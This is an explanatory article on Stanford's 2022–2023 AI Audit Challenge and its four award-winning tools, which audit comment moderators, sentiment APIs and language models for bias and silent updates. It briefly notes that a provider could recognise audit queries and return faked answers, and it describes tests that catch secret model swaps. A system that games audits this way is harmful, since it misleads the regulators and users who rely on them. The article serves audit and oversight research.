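# Stanford's AI Audit Challenge of 2022–2023 and the lessons of its winning entries

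## What was the AI Audit Challenge, and how were entries judged?

The AI Audit Challenge was a prize competition for tools that let outsiders test AI systems for illegal discrimination. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Cyber Policy Center ran it. They took entries from July 11 to October 10, 2022, and in 2023 a jury gave four awards, to AuditBot, Ceteris Paribus, End-User Audits and HateCheck.

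### What an AI audit is, and who can do one

An AI audit is a structured test of an AI system's behaviour against a stated standard, meant to hold someone to account for the result. A developer who measures how often a face-recognition program names the right person is doing ordinary performance testing. The test becomes an audit when someone compares the error rates for Black and white faces with what the law or a published policy allows, and a company or agency has to answer for any failure to meet that standard.

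The Stanford contest used anti-discrimination law as its standard. This law forbids discrimination against protected groups, whose members share a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability. The organizers also wanted tools that could find indirect discrimination, where a system never uses the trait itself but relies on something correlated with it, such as a home address, which can indicate race.

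Slides on AI auditing from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, trace the method to social scientists' tests of employers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported on applications they had sent to 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, varying the name on the résumé. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. In 2007 Lahey ran a similar test for age, using résumés of women aged 35 to 62, and found that a younger worker was 42 to 46 percent more likely to be offered an interview. The likely cause was economic stereotyping rather than personal prejudice, but a test by post, like an audit of software, records only the responses, so the reason for them has to be inferred.

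In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) uses this well-known audit to show what audits can do, and that the people who do them are usually researchers or journalists with technical skill and ample resources. Michelle Lam, the graduate student who led the End-User Audits entry, told Stanford HAI that experts cannot practically audit on behalf of everyone whom algorithms harm, and often know little about the harms.

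The auditor could be the company's own staff, a firm the company hires, a regulator, a university team or a newspaper. Strictly defined, a third-party audit is done by people who neither built the system nor take pay from those who did. In practice people use the phrase more loosely. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* covers a wider range of arrangements, including OpenAI's partnerships with AI safety institutes and its funding of outside research. Research that a developer pays for would not meet the strict definition, however careful the researchers are.

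### Why outsiders see only a black box

Most outsiders reach a commercial AI system through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to the company's system and receive its outputs. This limits them to black-box testing, in which they examine inputs and outputs without seeing the system's code, training data or internal workings. An auditor might write a hundred prompts about Muslims, swap in "Christians", send both sets and compare the replies. The comparison can reveal a difference in treatment, but not whether the training data, a later filter or some other part of the system caused it. The company may also replace the model behind the API the following week.

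In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) describes that claim as unsubstantiated. It also notes that calls for audits often don't specify what access the auditor should have, even though an audit's effectiveness can depend on that access, and that some leading developers keep most details of their models private.

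In Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* (2022), organizers Marietje Schaake and Jack Clark wrote that looking inside a deployed proprietary system was "quasi-impossible". They cited a New Jersey man whom police wrongly accused after a false facial-recognition match, and a drug-addiction risk algorithm with a disparate impact on women. They proposed better testing tools, but the contest could not oblige any company to open its systems, so entrants who chose a proprietary target had to work with whatever access the public already had.

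### Where the contest came from

The idea for the challenge came from "Innovating AI Governance", a series of workshops that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society held with the Rockefeller Foundation in the spring of 2021. The workshops were meant to turn high-level principles and voluntary ethics guidelines into things people could use. According to the institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems*, one group looked for a way to encourage new auditing techniques. After a series of design exercises, it chose a contest because that could attract a wide range of designers. The workshops also produced a plan to certify responsible AI systems and a model for sharing data between providers.

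The Rockefeller Foundation then funded the challenge with a grant of $109,659 for the period from September 30, 2021 to September 29, 2023, according to its grant record, *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021*. The grant's stated purpose was a competition to create third-party auditing systems that would help people understand the potential harm of new AI tools and inform regulation. The organizers narrowed the subject when they wrote the rules, calling bias and illegal discrimination their "first target risk", which suggests they had later rounds on other harms in mind.

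Jack Clark, Rob Reich and Marietje Schaake chaired the contest. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and writes the newsletter *Import AI*. Reich was a faculty associate director at HAI. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was international policy director at the Cyber Policy Center. Clark and Schaake also sat on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's advisory board, which helps explain how an idea from Toronto ended up at Stanford.

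The launch announcement named three jurors:

- Deborah Raji, a fellow at Mozilla
- Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute
- William Isaac, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory

A separate advisory board was meant to help entrants understand how AI models and legal obligations interact. Its members included Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA; Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador at the United Nations; and Gillian Hadfield, the director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. In *Import AI 297*, Clark (2022) also listed the European politician Eva Kaili among the jurors and advisers, but did not say which she was.

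### What people could enter

Any person or organization in the world, including companies but not public administrations, could enter alone or in a group. Entrants could submit as many entries as they liked, in English, and they kept the intellectual property. Entries were public by default, though a team could ask for confidentiality on security, safety or commercial grounds. Teams could refine their work in workshops before the jury saw it. Winners could spend the prize money however they wished.

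Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge* was open to models, datasets, tools and other solutions for auditing two main kinds of target. One was deployed systems in public or private use, such as COMPAS, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the Danish police platform POL-INTEL. The other was open-source models that companies build into their products, such as the language model BERT, which the Google and Bing search engines both used, and YOLO, a family of programs that detect objects in video. Datasets used in deployed systems, such as the image collection ImageNet, also qualified.

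The choice of target greatly affected what an entrant could examine and how closely the findings applied to a product. Anyone can download BERT and inspect its internals, but a bias found there may not carry over to a search engine that uses BERT as one component among many. An entrant who tested GPT-3 through its API was closer to what customers received but knew much less about why the system behaved as it did.

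The organizers named regulators, civil society and journalists as the intended users. Few people in those groups write code for a living, which explains much of what the jury had to look for.

### The eight criteria

Jurors awarded points on eight criteria, which Stanford HAI phrased as questions:

| Criterion | What the jury asked |
|---|---|
| Insights | What did people learn by using the tool? |
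| Alignment | How firmly does the audit rest on legal and policy needs? |
| Impact | How many people stand to benefit? |
| Ease of use | Can regulators, journalists and civil society groups use it? |
| Scalability | Does it work at scale, or in other contexts? |
| Replicability | Do other users get the same results from the same systems? |
| Documentation | How well do the entrants explain their findings? |
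| Sustainability | Can the tool last, financially and environmentally? |

The published rules don't give weights for these criteria. Taken at face value, the criteria awarded most of the points for whether people would adopt a tool and keep using it, and relatively few for what it had already found.

Alignment was probably the hardest criterion to meet. Whether a statistical difference between groups in a system's outputs amounts to illegal discrimination depends on the setting and the law that applies there. One team of finalists, led from the University of Leeds, gave the example of throat cancer, which is more common in men, so a sound medical model should give men and women different predictions. The contest was open worldwide and its rules named no statute, so each team had to decide which legal standard its tool should serve.

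The list also had no criterion that directly covered validity, meaning whether a tool measures what it is supposed to measure. Replicability comes closest, but a tool that consistently mislabels harmless sentences as discriminatory would still meet that criterion. Jurors could have raised validity under insights or documentation, but I would expect it to have been a separate criterion for tools that journalists might use to accuse a company of breaking the law.

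### Why tools came before papers

The organizers wrote that they were "less motivated by publishing in academic journals" than by practical investigations, tools and demonstrations. They said the contest would directly fund the use of auditing tools on real systems, unlike ACM FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

The organisers reasoned that research had already documented plenty of bias, but the intended users had no means of checking for it themselves. The contest page cites emotion-recognition tools that rated Black people as angrier than white people even when they smiled to the same degree, and commercial vision software that performed worse on people of colour. Clark argued that the AI ecosystem is only as robust as the tools available to critique it, that those tools were underdeveloped, and that a competition might help create a culture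 of critique. The launch announcement added that if government officials can test what a system does, they can set broad objectives, leave companies to decide how to meet them, and check companies' claims about their products.

The preference for tools did not exclude academic work. The HateCheck team had already published at leading language-processing conferences, and End-User Audits was also based on a research paper. Both teams had built something that other people could run.

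### From ranked prizes to four "horizontal awards"

The original plan was to rank the winners and divide $71,000 among them, a little under two thirds of the Rockefeller grant. Two first prizes of $25,000 each would leave $21,000 for second and third place. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the awards were still expected to be announced in early 2023.

The jury did something else. From the entries Stanford picked 19 finalists, whom it listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists*, and the jury gave four of them what the contest page calls "horizontal awards". These are unranked, and each recognizes a different strength. The titles appear in the programme of the public showcase, Stanford HAI's *Advancing AI Audit* (2023):

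| Award | Entry | Team | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest Potential | AuditBot | Neal Lathia, Monzo Bank | Re-tests a commercial text-analysis API every week |
| Most Promising for Auditing LLMs | Ceteris Paribus | Adarsh Jeewajee, Edward Chen and colleagues, Stanford | Searches large language models (LLMs) for discriminatory outputs, with a person steering |
| Most Innovative and Empowering to the Public | End-User Audits | Michelle Lam and colleagues, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania | Lets people without technical training audit a comment-moderation system |
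| Best Holistic Evaluation and Benchmarking | HateCheck | Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and Bertie Vidgen, Oxford | Probes hate-speech detectors with more than 36,000 test cases in 11 languages |

Lathia's *AuditBot* slides give his award the same title. People at Stanford, the host university, led two of the four teams. The university's contest page describes the jury as independent.

Stanford has not publicly explained how it divided the money among the four or why the jury dropped the ranking. The scores cannot be inferred from the award titles, which do not match the eight criteria. It would be a mistake to call any of the four the overall winner or to credit any with a $25,000 prize.

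The exact day of the announcement is not public either, only the year. The winners presented their tools in ten-minute slots at the online showcase on June 27, 2023, before two panel discussions. The launch announcement is dated July 11, 2022, the day applications opened, although the launch work is dated to May 2022 in the annual report and the launch itself to "last August" in the showcase programme.

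## What did HateCheck and IndieLabel find in systems that moderate comments?

HateCheck and IndieLabel, the tool behind the End-User Audits entry, both tested Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. In HateCheck, researchers decide what to test and supply the test sentences, while IndieLabel lets ordinary users look for the problems that matter to them.

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 and has never charged for it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. A publisher's program sends in a comment and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for attributes such as "toxicity", "profanity" and "identity attack". Publishers decide what happens at a given score. Some pass the comment to a human moderator, and others reject it automatically.

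Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, since it attacks people for belonging to a protected group. The HateCheck team therefore used the "identity attack" score, with a cutoff of 50 percent for labeling a comment hateful, whereas IndieLabel uses the toxicity score. The two sets of findings concern different outputs of the same service.

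### How the HateCheck team chose its tests

Developers usually evaluate a hate-speech detector by its overall score on labeled posts that they held back from its training data. This score can be misleading. If nearly every post that mentions Muslims in both the training and test data is hateful, a detector can score well just by flagging posts that contain the word "Muslims".

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses functional tests, a method from software engineering. Each test checks one specific ability with a batch of inputs whose right answers the tester already knows. For example, one test covers hate expressed with profanity, and another covers harmless swearing.

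Of HateCheck's 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. The team wrote each harmless sentence as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. For example, a detector that reacts only to the word "immigrants" must misclassify either "I hate immigrants" or "I love immigrants".

To decide what to test, the experts who wrote HateCheck reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Most interviewees had no technical background, but most had received online hate themselves. Several complained about how moderation systems treat counter speech, meaning replies that oppose a hateful comment. One explained that when people quote a hateful comment to call out its author, the system picks up the quotation. The researchers turned that complaint into a test.

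The reviews and interviews produced a list of 59 abilities, which the team cut to 29. They dropped any that depended on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and any without broad agreement on the right answer, such as judging whether a joke is hateful.

Most of the sentences come from templates like "I hate [group]", which the team filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Every group gets the same sentences, so differences in wording can't explain why a detector does worse on one group.

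Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five of them judging each of the 3,901 sentences. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed those and everything else built from the same templates, which left 3,728 English test cases.

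### What Perspective got wrong

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja, a commercial competitor from Two Hat, in January 2021. The table shows the percentage of cases each service classified correctly.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" and similar | Hateful | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100.0 | 4.5 |
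| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| "I love [group]" and similar | Not hateful | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes the hate | Not hateful | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter speech that refers to the hate | Not hateful | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Not hateful | 28.4 | 18.5 |
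| All hateful cases | Hateful | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful cases | Not hateful | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All cases | | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective was good at catching hate, but it often mistook harmless sentences for hateful ones. It correctly classified only 5 of the 133 test sentences that negated a hateful statement. It also flagged more than four in five of the test sentences that quoted a hateful comment in order to condemn it.

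Perspective's total of 76.6 percent does not show any of this. It is also less impressive than it looks, because 68.8 percent of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would score less than eight points lower. SiftNinja had the opposite problem. It was right on 86.6 percent of the harmless sentences but missed nearly all the hate, and a program that never flagged anything would have had a total only two points below SiftNinja's.

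SiftNinja flagged half of the hateful uses of slurs and more than 80 percent of the reclaimed ones. The researchers concluded that all four detectors they tested relied to some extent on simple keyword rules. Perspective's results for individual slurs support this. It wrongly flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of a variant of the N-word and all 32 reclaimed uses of two anti-gay slurs, but passed 11 of the 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch".

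Perspective was almost equally accurate for all seven groups, scoring between 79.6 and 80.8 percent on sentences that differed only in the group they named. Accuracy varied far more for the other two detectors, which the team had built by training BERT on collections of tweets. One of them correctly classified 34.9 percent of the sentences about women, compared with about 70 percent or more for every other group.

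Perspective was unfair to the people who tend to write the sentences it wrongly flags. Gay people are the ones who reclaim anti-gay slurs, and members of a targeted group have the most reason to answer hate directed at it. An auditor who compared only accuracy across groups would have missed this unfairness. HateCheck shows the errors on such sentences, but not how often they occur on a real website, because its sentences are not a sample of real comments.

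The researchers also chose the 50 percent cutoff. A publisher with a higher cutoff would flag fewer harmless comments and miss more hateful ones. How much that would help depends on whether Perspective gives sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" lower scores than real threats, and results at a single cutoff can't show that.

### Why a good score proves little

A bad result on HateCheck is much more informative than a good one. A detector that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful has a problem, whatever else it can do. Passing a test shows that a detector lacks one particular weakness, but doesn't show that it has the corresponding strength in general, a limit that Röttger and colleagues call negative predictive power.

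HateCheck's test sentences average fewer than nine words, and most come from templates. A detector could handle all of them and still fail on a long, sarcastic post or on a slur that became popular last month. The test cases are also public, so a developer can train on them. The team suggests adding similar examples to training data to fix weaknesses, but a high score on the same tests would then be weaker evidence that the detector works on other posts.

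The tests also cannot explain why a system fails. The two BERT detectors, which had the same architecture but different training data, failed on different cases, which suggests that the data matter a great deal. Outsiders could not make even this kind of comparison for Perspective.

The contest entry covered ten languages in addition to the original English, and a companion suite, HatemojiCheck, tested hate expressed with emoji, for example where an emoji replaces an insult. Good performance in English may not carry over to other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

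### How an IndieLabel audit works

The HateCheck team removed every case on which people disagreed, which gave it clear right answers but left out much of what moderators argue about. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) started instead with users who notice harms that experts miss. Those users lack the time to audit a whole system, which normally means labeling thousands of its outputs by hand.

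IndieLabel cuts that work to about 20 comments. The user rates each on a five-point scale, which the tool's code, *indie-label*, numbers from 0 ("Not at all toxic") to 4 ("Extremely toxic"). The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with more near the line between toxic and nontoxic, where ratings best distinguish one person's opinions from another's.

The tool then predicts how the same user would rate the rest of the dataset. It does this with collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend products that similar customers liked. This requires data that records each earlier rater's answers separately, rather than only an average score per comment.

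In an invented example, an auditor named Ana has rated comments A, B and C. Two earlier raters have rated those three and also comment D, which Ana has never seen.

| Comment | Ana | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: swearing aimed at nobody | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B: a veiled insult to immigrants | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C: a reclaimed slur | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D: another veiled insult | ? | 4 | 0 |

Ana differs from Rater 1 by an average of one third of a point and from Rater 2 by 3 points. A simple way to turn these distances into weights is to divide 1 by 1 plus the distance. Rater 1 gets 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 0.75, and Rater 2 gets 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. The predicted rating for D is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, or "very toxic". A plain average of the two ratings would be 2. If Perspective's score for D corresponds to a 1, the tool has found a comment that Perspective probably rates as less toxic than Ana would.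 The real tool trains a model on many more ratings, but it also predicts one person's opinions from other people's.

Stanford HAI reports that training takes about 30 seconds. The user then picks a topic from a menu or creates one from a set of words. A chart shows where Perspective's scores for comments on that topic agree or disagree with the user's predicted ratings. The user reads the comments on which they disagree, selects examples, notes why they are or aren't toxic, and puts them into a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

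IndieLabel measures how far Perspective departs from the user's own opinion, whereas most tests of a classifier use an official set of labels as the standard.

### What 17 users found

Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective, which they chose partly so they could compare the results with earlier expert audits. Working independently, the participants found problems that the experts had found. They also raised issues that Lam and colleagues call previously underreported. Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it flagged too many reclaimed slurs. Some participants found that it also flagged too much discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

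The finding about reclaimed slurs was only partly new, because Röttger and colleagues had measured the same weakness in 2020. Two very different methods arrived at it, which makes it more credible but weakens the claim that users see problems experts can't.

Veiled hate supports that claim better. Perspective got 85 percent of HateCheck's test for implicit hate right, but the sentences in that test name the group and are fairly blunt, such as one saying its members "belong in a zoo". People who know from experience how others insult their community are likely to recognize much subtler versions, which a researcher would struggle to put into a template. In a review of later work, Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate that takes background knowledge to understand.

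The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it to insult someone, while others wanted it gone from their community altogether. HateCheck's rules would have excluded such a case. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers need to know about these differences and then decide explicitly which position to build into their system. Seventeen participants are far too few to show how many users hold each view.

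### How far predicted ratings count as evidence

A company that receives an IndieLabel report could object, with some justification, that the auditor never rated most of the comments it is based on. In the invented example, if Ana had rated comment C as 4 instead of 1, the prediction for D would have dropped from 3 ("very toxic") to 2.25 ("moderately toxic"). A single rating matters less when the auditor gives 20, but each prediction is still an estimate of what the auditor would say.

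A personal estimate of toxicity is probably more accurate than a universal one. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people, who judged comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a classifier such as Perspective to the individual improved its accuracy by 86 percent on average.

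The greater worry is that few of the earlier raters may resemble the auditor. The model would then have to base its predictions on ratings from people who see things differently, and those predictions would drift toward the majority view. Small communities, which the tool is supposed to help, would suffer most. The error would usually hide a disagreement between the auditor and Perspective, but it could also show one that doesn't exist.

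How much this matters depends on what the auditor claims in the report. If the auditor lists 15 comments that they have read and judged to be wrongly flagged, the list is direct evidence of their opinion, since the predictions only helped to find the comments. A claim that Perspective wrongly flags 40 percent of comments on a topic is much weaker if the 40 percent comes from predicted ratings. The auditor could check it by rating a random 50 of those comments by hand and comparing these ratings with the predictions. This would take a few minutes and make the report much harder to dismiss.

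HateCheck's definition of a protected group broadly follows the UK's Equality Act, the US Civil Rights Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An IndieLabel report rests on one user's opinion, so it would lack that legal basis even if its predictions were perfect.

### What became of the tools, and of Perspective

The Stanford team later released IndieLabel to the public with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a group that collects reports of flaws in AI systems. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues justify the release with a case from Twitter. In 2020, users noticed that the site's automatic image cropping favored white faces and women, although Twitter had apparently tested for such bias and found none.

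Users of the public version can send their reports to ARVA's AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). In 2024 AVID's *Tools for vulnerability discovery* described this version as the only live public deployment of IndieLabel. In May 2026 AVID's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed the app as "sleeping", meaning idle rather than withdrawn. Although the tool was meant for whole communities, it doesn't seem to have had many visitors at that point.

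Sending reports to a database also changes what an audit can achieve. Lam preferred that platforms let users audit a system before launch, so that the reports would reach people able to change it. Without the company's cooperation, she said, auditors have to rely on public pressure. Companies were experimenting with user feedback at the time of the AI Audit Challenge. OpenAI, for example, ran a contest for reports of problematic ChatGPT outputs. But Deng et al. (2022) saw a wide gap between research on user-led auditing and industry practice.

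Later projects have moved from single users to communities, and from comment filters to language models. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what each person was trying to do and whether they thought it worked. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, says that finding the best way to support user auditors remains a challenge. It notes that practitioners rely on crowdworking platforms, which may not produce the best results.

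Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and then close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

The closure will make HateCheck's results for Perspective impossible to repeat. They were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to nontoxic and 232 went the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. HateCheck's figures describe Perspective as it was in December 2020, and nobody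 outside Jigsaw can tell when, or by how much, they became outdated.

Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's output by publishing its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to study old scores, but they can't run the model on new sentences. An IndieLabel audit could in principle use stored scores too, but its report would go to a developer that no longer operates the system.

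Perspective may also look worse than its competitors because it was easier to examine. Jigsaw itself published an early finding that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues warn that no comparable evidence exists for closed competitors.

The possible replacements for Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without notice, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models with downloadable weights, let users define harmful content in the prompt, so two publishers using the same model may enforce different rules. HateCheck can test any of these systems because it needs only their outputs, but an auditor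 testing Llama Guard or ShieldGemma would have to record both the model and the prompt so that others could reproduce the result.

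## What could AuditBot and Ceteris Paribus show about models behind an API?

When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, HateCheck's figures went out of date and nobody outside the company could tell. AuditBot was a prototype meant to catch such changes by testing the same service every week. Ceteris Paribus, also a prototype, was meant to test whether a language model treats people differently because of the group they belong to.

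### How AuditBot worked

Neal Lathia built AuditBot after working on machine learning at Monzo, a British app-only bank. Banks go through regular audits of their decision systems, which in Lathia's experience take a lot of time and labor and are poorly suited to AI services that a company rents from a vendor.

He combined two existing ideas, the model card and the status page. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, its known risks and, often, how well it performs against other models. The developer usually writes it, and it doesn't change until somebody updates it by hand. A status page is a web page where a software company shows whether its service is running and how quickly it responds. It stays current but doesn't cover the quality of the answers. AuditBot published the performance figures of a model card on a page that updated itself like a status page,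 and the person running it did not work for the company that made the model.

The program repeated four steps every week:

1. It took an open dataset from Hugging Face, in this case film reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes, already labeled positive or negative.
2. It sent each review to Google's sentiment service, which judges whether a text is positive or negative.
3. It compared the answers with the labels, calculated performance scores and kept a sample of the errors.
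4. It added the results to a public timeline.

The same routine would work for any service that can be tested on a dataset of correct answers. Lathia planned to add Amazon's sentiment service and to try speech recognition. He has since co-founded Gradient Labs, a customer-support company. His website still lists AuditBot's code as open source.

### What the weekly scores showed

Lathia reported the results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reviews the service called positive that were positive, and recall is the share of all positive reviews that it found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either measure is low. If a dataset has 100 positive reviews, and a service calls 90 reviews positive and is right about 72 of them, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 score is about 0.76.

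Google's service scored 0.77. Two open models that Lathia ran for comparison, versions of DistilBERT and BERTweet, each scored 0.66. He warned that the comparison might be unfair because he didn't know what data Google had trained its model on. If that data included these reviews or similar ones, Google's score would overstate how well the service handles new text.

The open models' scores are also surprisingly low. On a dataset that is half positive, a program that called every review positive would have an F1 score of 0.67. The DistilBERT version had been fine-tuned on SST-2, another collection of film-review sentences, so it should have done well. Lathia's setup of the comparison may partly explain the 0.66, so the gap is weak evidence of how good Google's service was.

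More important for AuditBot's purpose, Google's results stayed the same from October to December 2022. But a steady score doesn't prove that a model hasn't changed. Suppose a service classifies 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly. After an update, it gets 50 of those 800 wrong but corrects 50 of its earlier errors. Accuracy is still 80 percent, although one answer in ten has changed. F1 would also stay the same if the changes fell evenly on positive and negative reviews. The timeline would stay flat even if all 50 new errors were in reviews of films by Black directors.

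Comparing the answers one by one would reveal the change. AuditBot's sample of errors might have included some of the new ones, but a complete record of every answer would have been easy to keep and much more useful. Another finalist, Meerkat, came closer to this. According to Stanford HAI, its team audited updates to three commercial image-recognition services with "change lists" describing how each update affected users.

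The contest's first target was discrimination, but AuditBot measured accuracy instead. Its design would still have allowed a discrimination test. With HateCheck's fixed tests as the dataset and results split by group, the same program could have tracked how a hate-speech detector treated each group from week to week.

Lathia himself warned that a company could recognize queries from an open dataset and return fake answers, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

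### Later methods for detecting a changed model

Researchers now use statistical tests to check whether a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) says a good test must raise few false alarms, miss few real changes and cost little enough to run on many services. Testing is harder for language models than for film-review classifiers because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different replies to one prompt may come from the same model.

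Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got around this by tracking the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. They do this repeatedly, average the logarithms for each token, and measure how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch. The results vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed. To see whether a difference is more than noise, they mix the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a difference as large.

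They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared it with two alternatives. One was a 100-question algebra test that compared accuracy question by question, which AuditBot did not do. In the example above, this test's measure of change would be 0.10, although total accuracy would not change. The other was Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of replies and which Carlos Guestrin, a member of the Ceteris Paribus team, had helped to develop. In the table, detection is the chance that a method ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

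| Method | Detection | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test, question by question | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The top two methods, the new one and the algebra test, have overlapping margins of error, so the new method's main advantage is its lower price. But at AuditBot's weekly pace, the algebra test would cost only about $2 a year for each model. Question-by-question testing would therefore have been affordable for AuditBot, although weekly tests could detect a change up to a week late.

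Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers could not confirm the changes, so they flagged only very large jumps. When they asked about some earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

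The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. Without those probabilities, an auditor has to work from the text of the replies. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares features such as word count and the share of long words in two batches of replies.

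Text alone can also expose a provider that swaps in another model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the model the customer had paid for. The test can distinguish a swap from a legitimate change of settings because a change of settings shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a swap affects only some of them. When a different model wrote 10 percent of the replies, the test caught the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. The test requires a copy of the promised model, so an outsider could not use it on a closed service like Google's.

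These tests would be less necessary if companies disclosed their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine model developers that run their own APIs. All nine used version names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor who notes the code can later check that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so running even a weekly bot might breach the contract.

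### How Ceteris Paribus searched for discrimination

"Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal", and the name describes a paired prompt, in which two requests are identical except for the group they mention or suggest. Stanford Law School gives an example from research by its professor Julian Nyarko. When someone asked GPT-4 how much to pay for the same used bicycle, the advice depended on whether the seller's name was Jamal Washington or one that suggested a different race.

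The hard part is thinking of the right prompts. HateCheck used prompts written in advance and IndieLabel's users searched through existing comments, but Ceteris Paribus needed no data to start with. According to Stanford HAI, the auditor enters a topic and a list of protected groups, and the tool generates examples in which the language model may be discriminating. From time to time the auditor keeps the interesting examples and removes the off-topic ones. The tool then looks for more examples like those the auditor kept and summarizes the patterns it has found.

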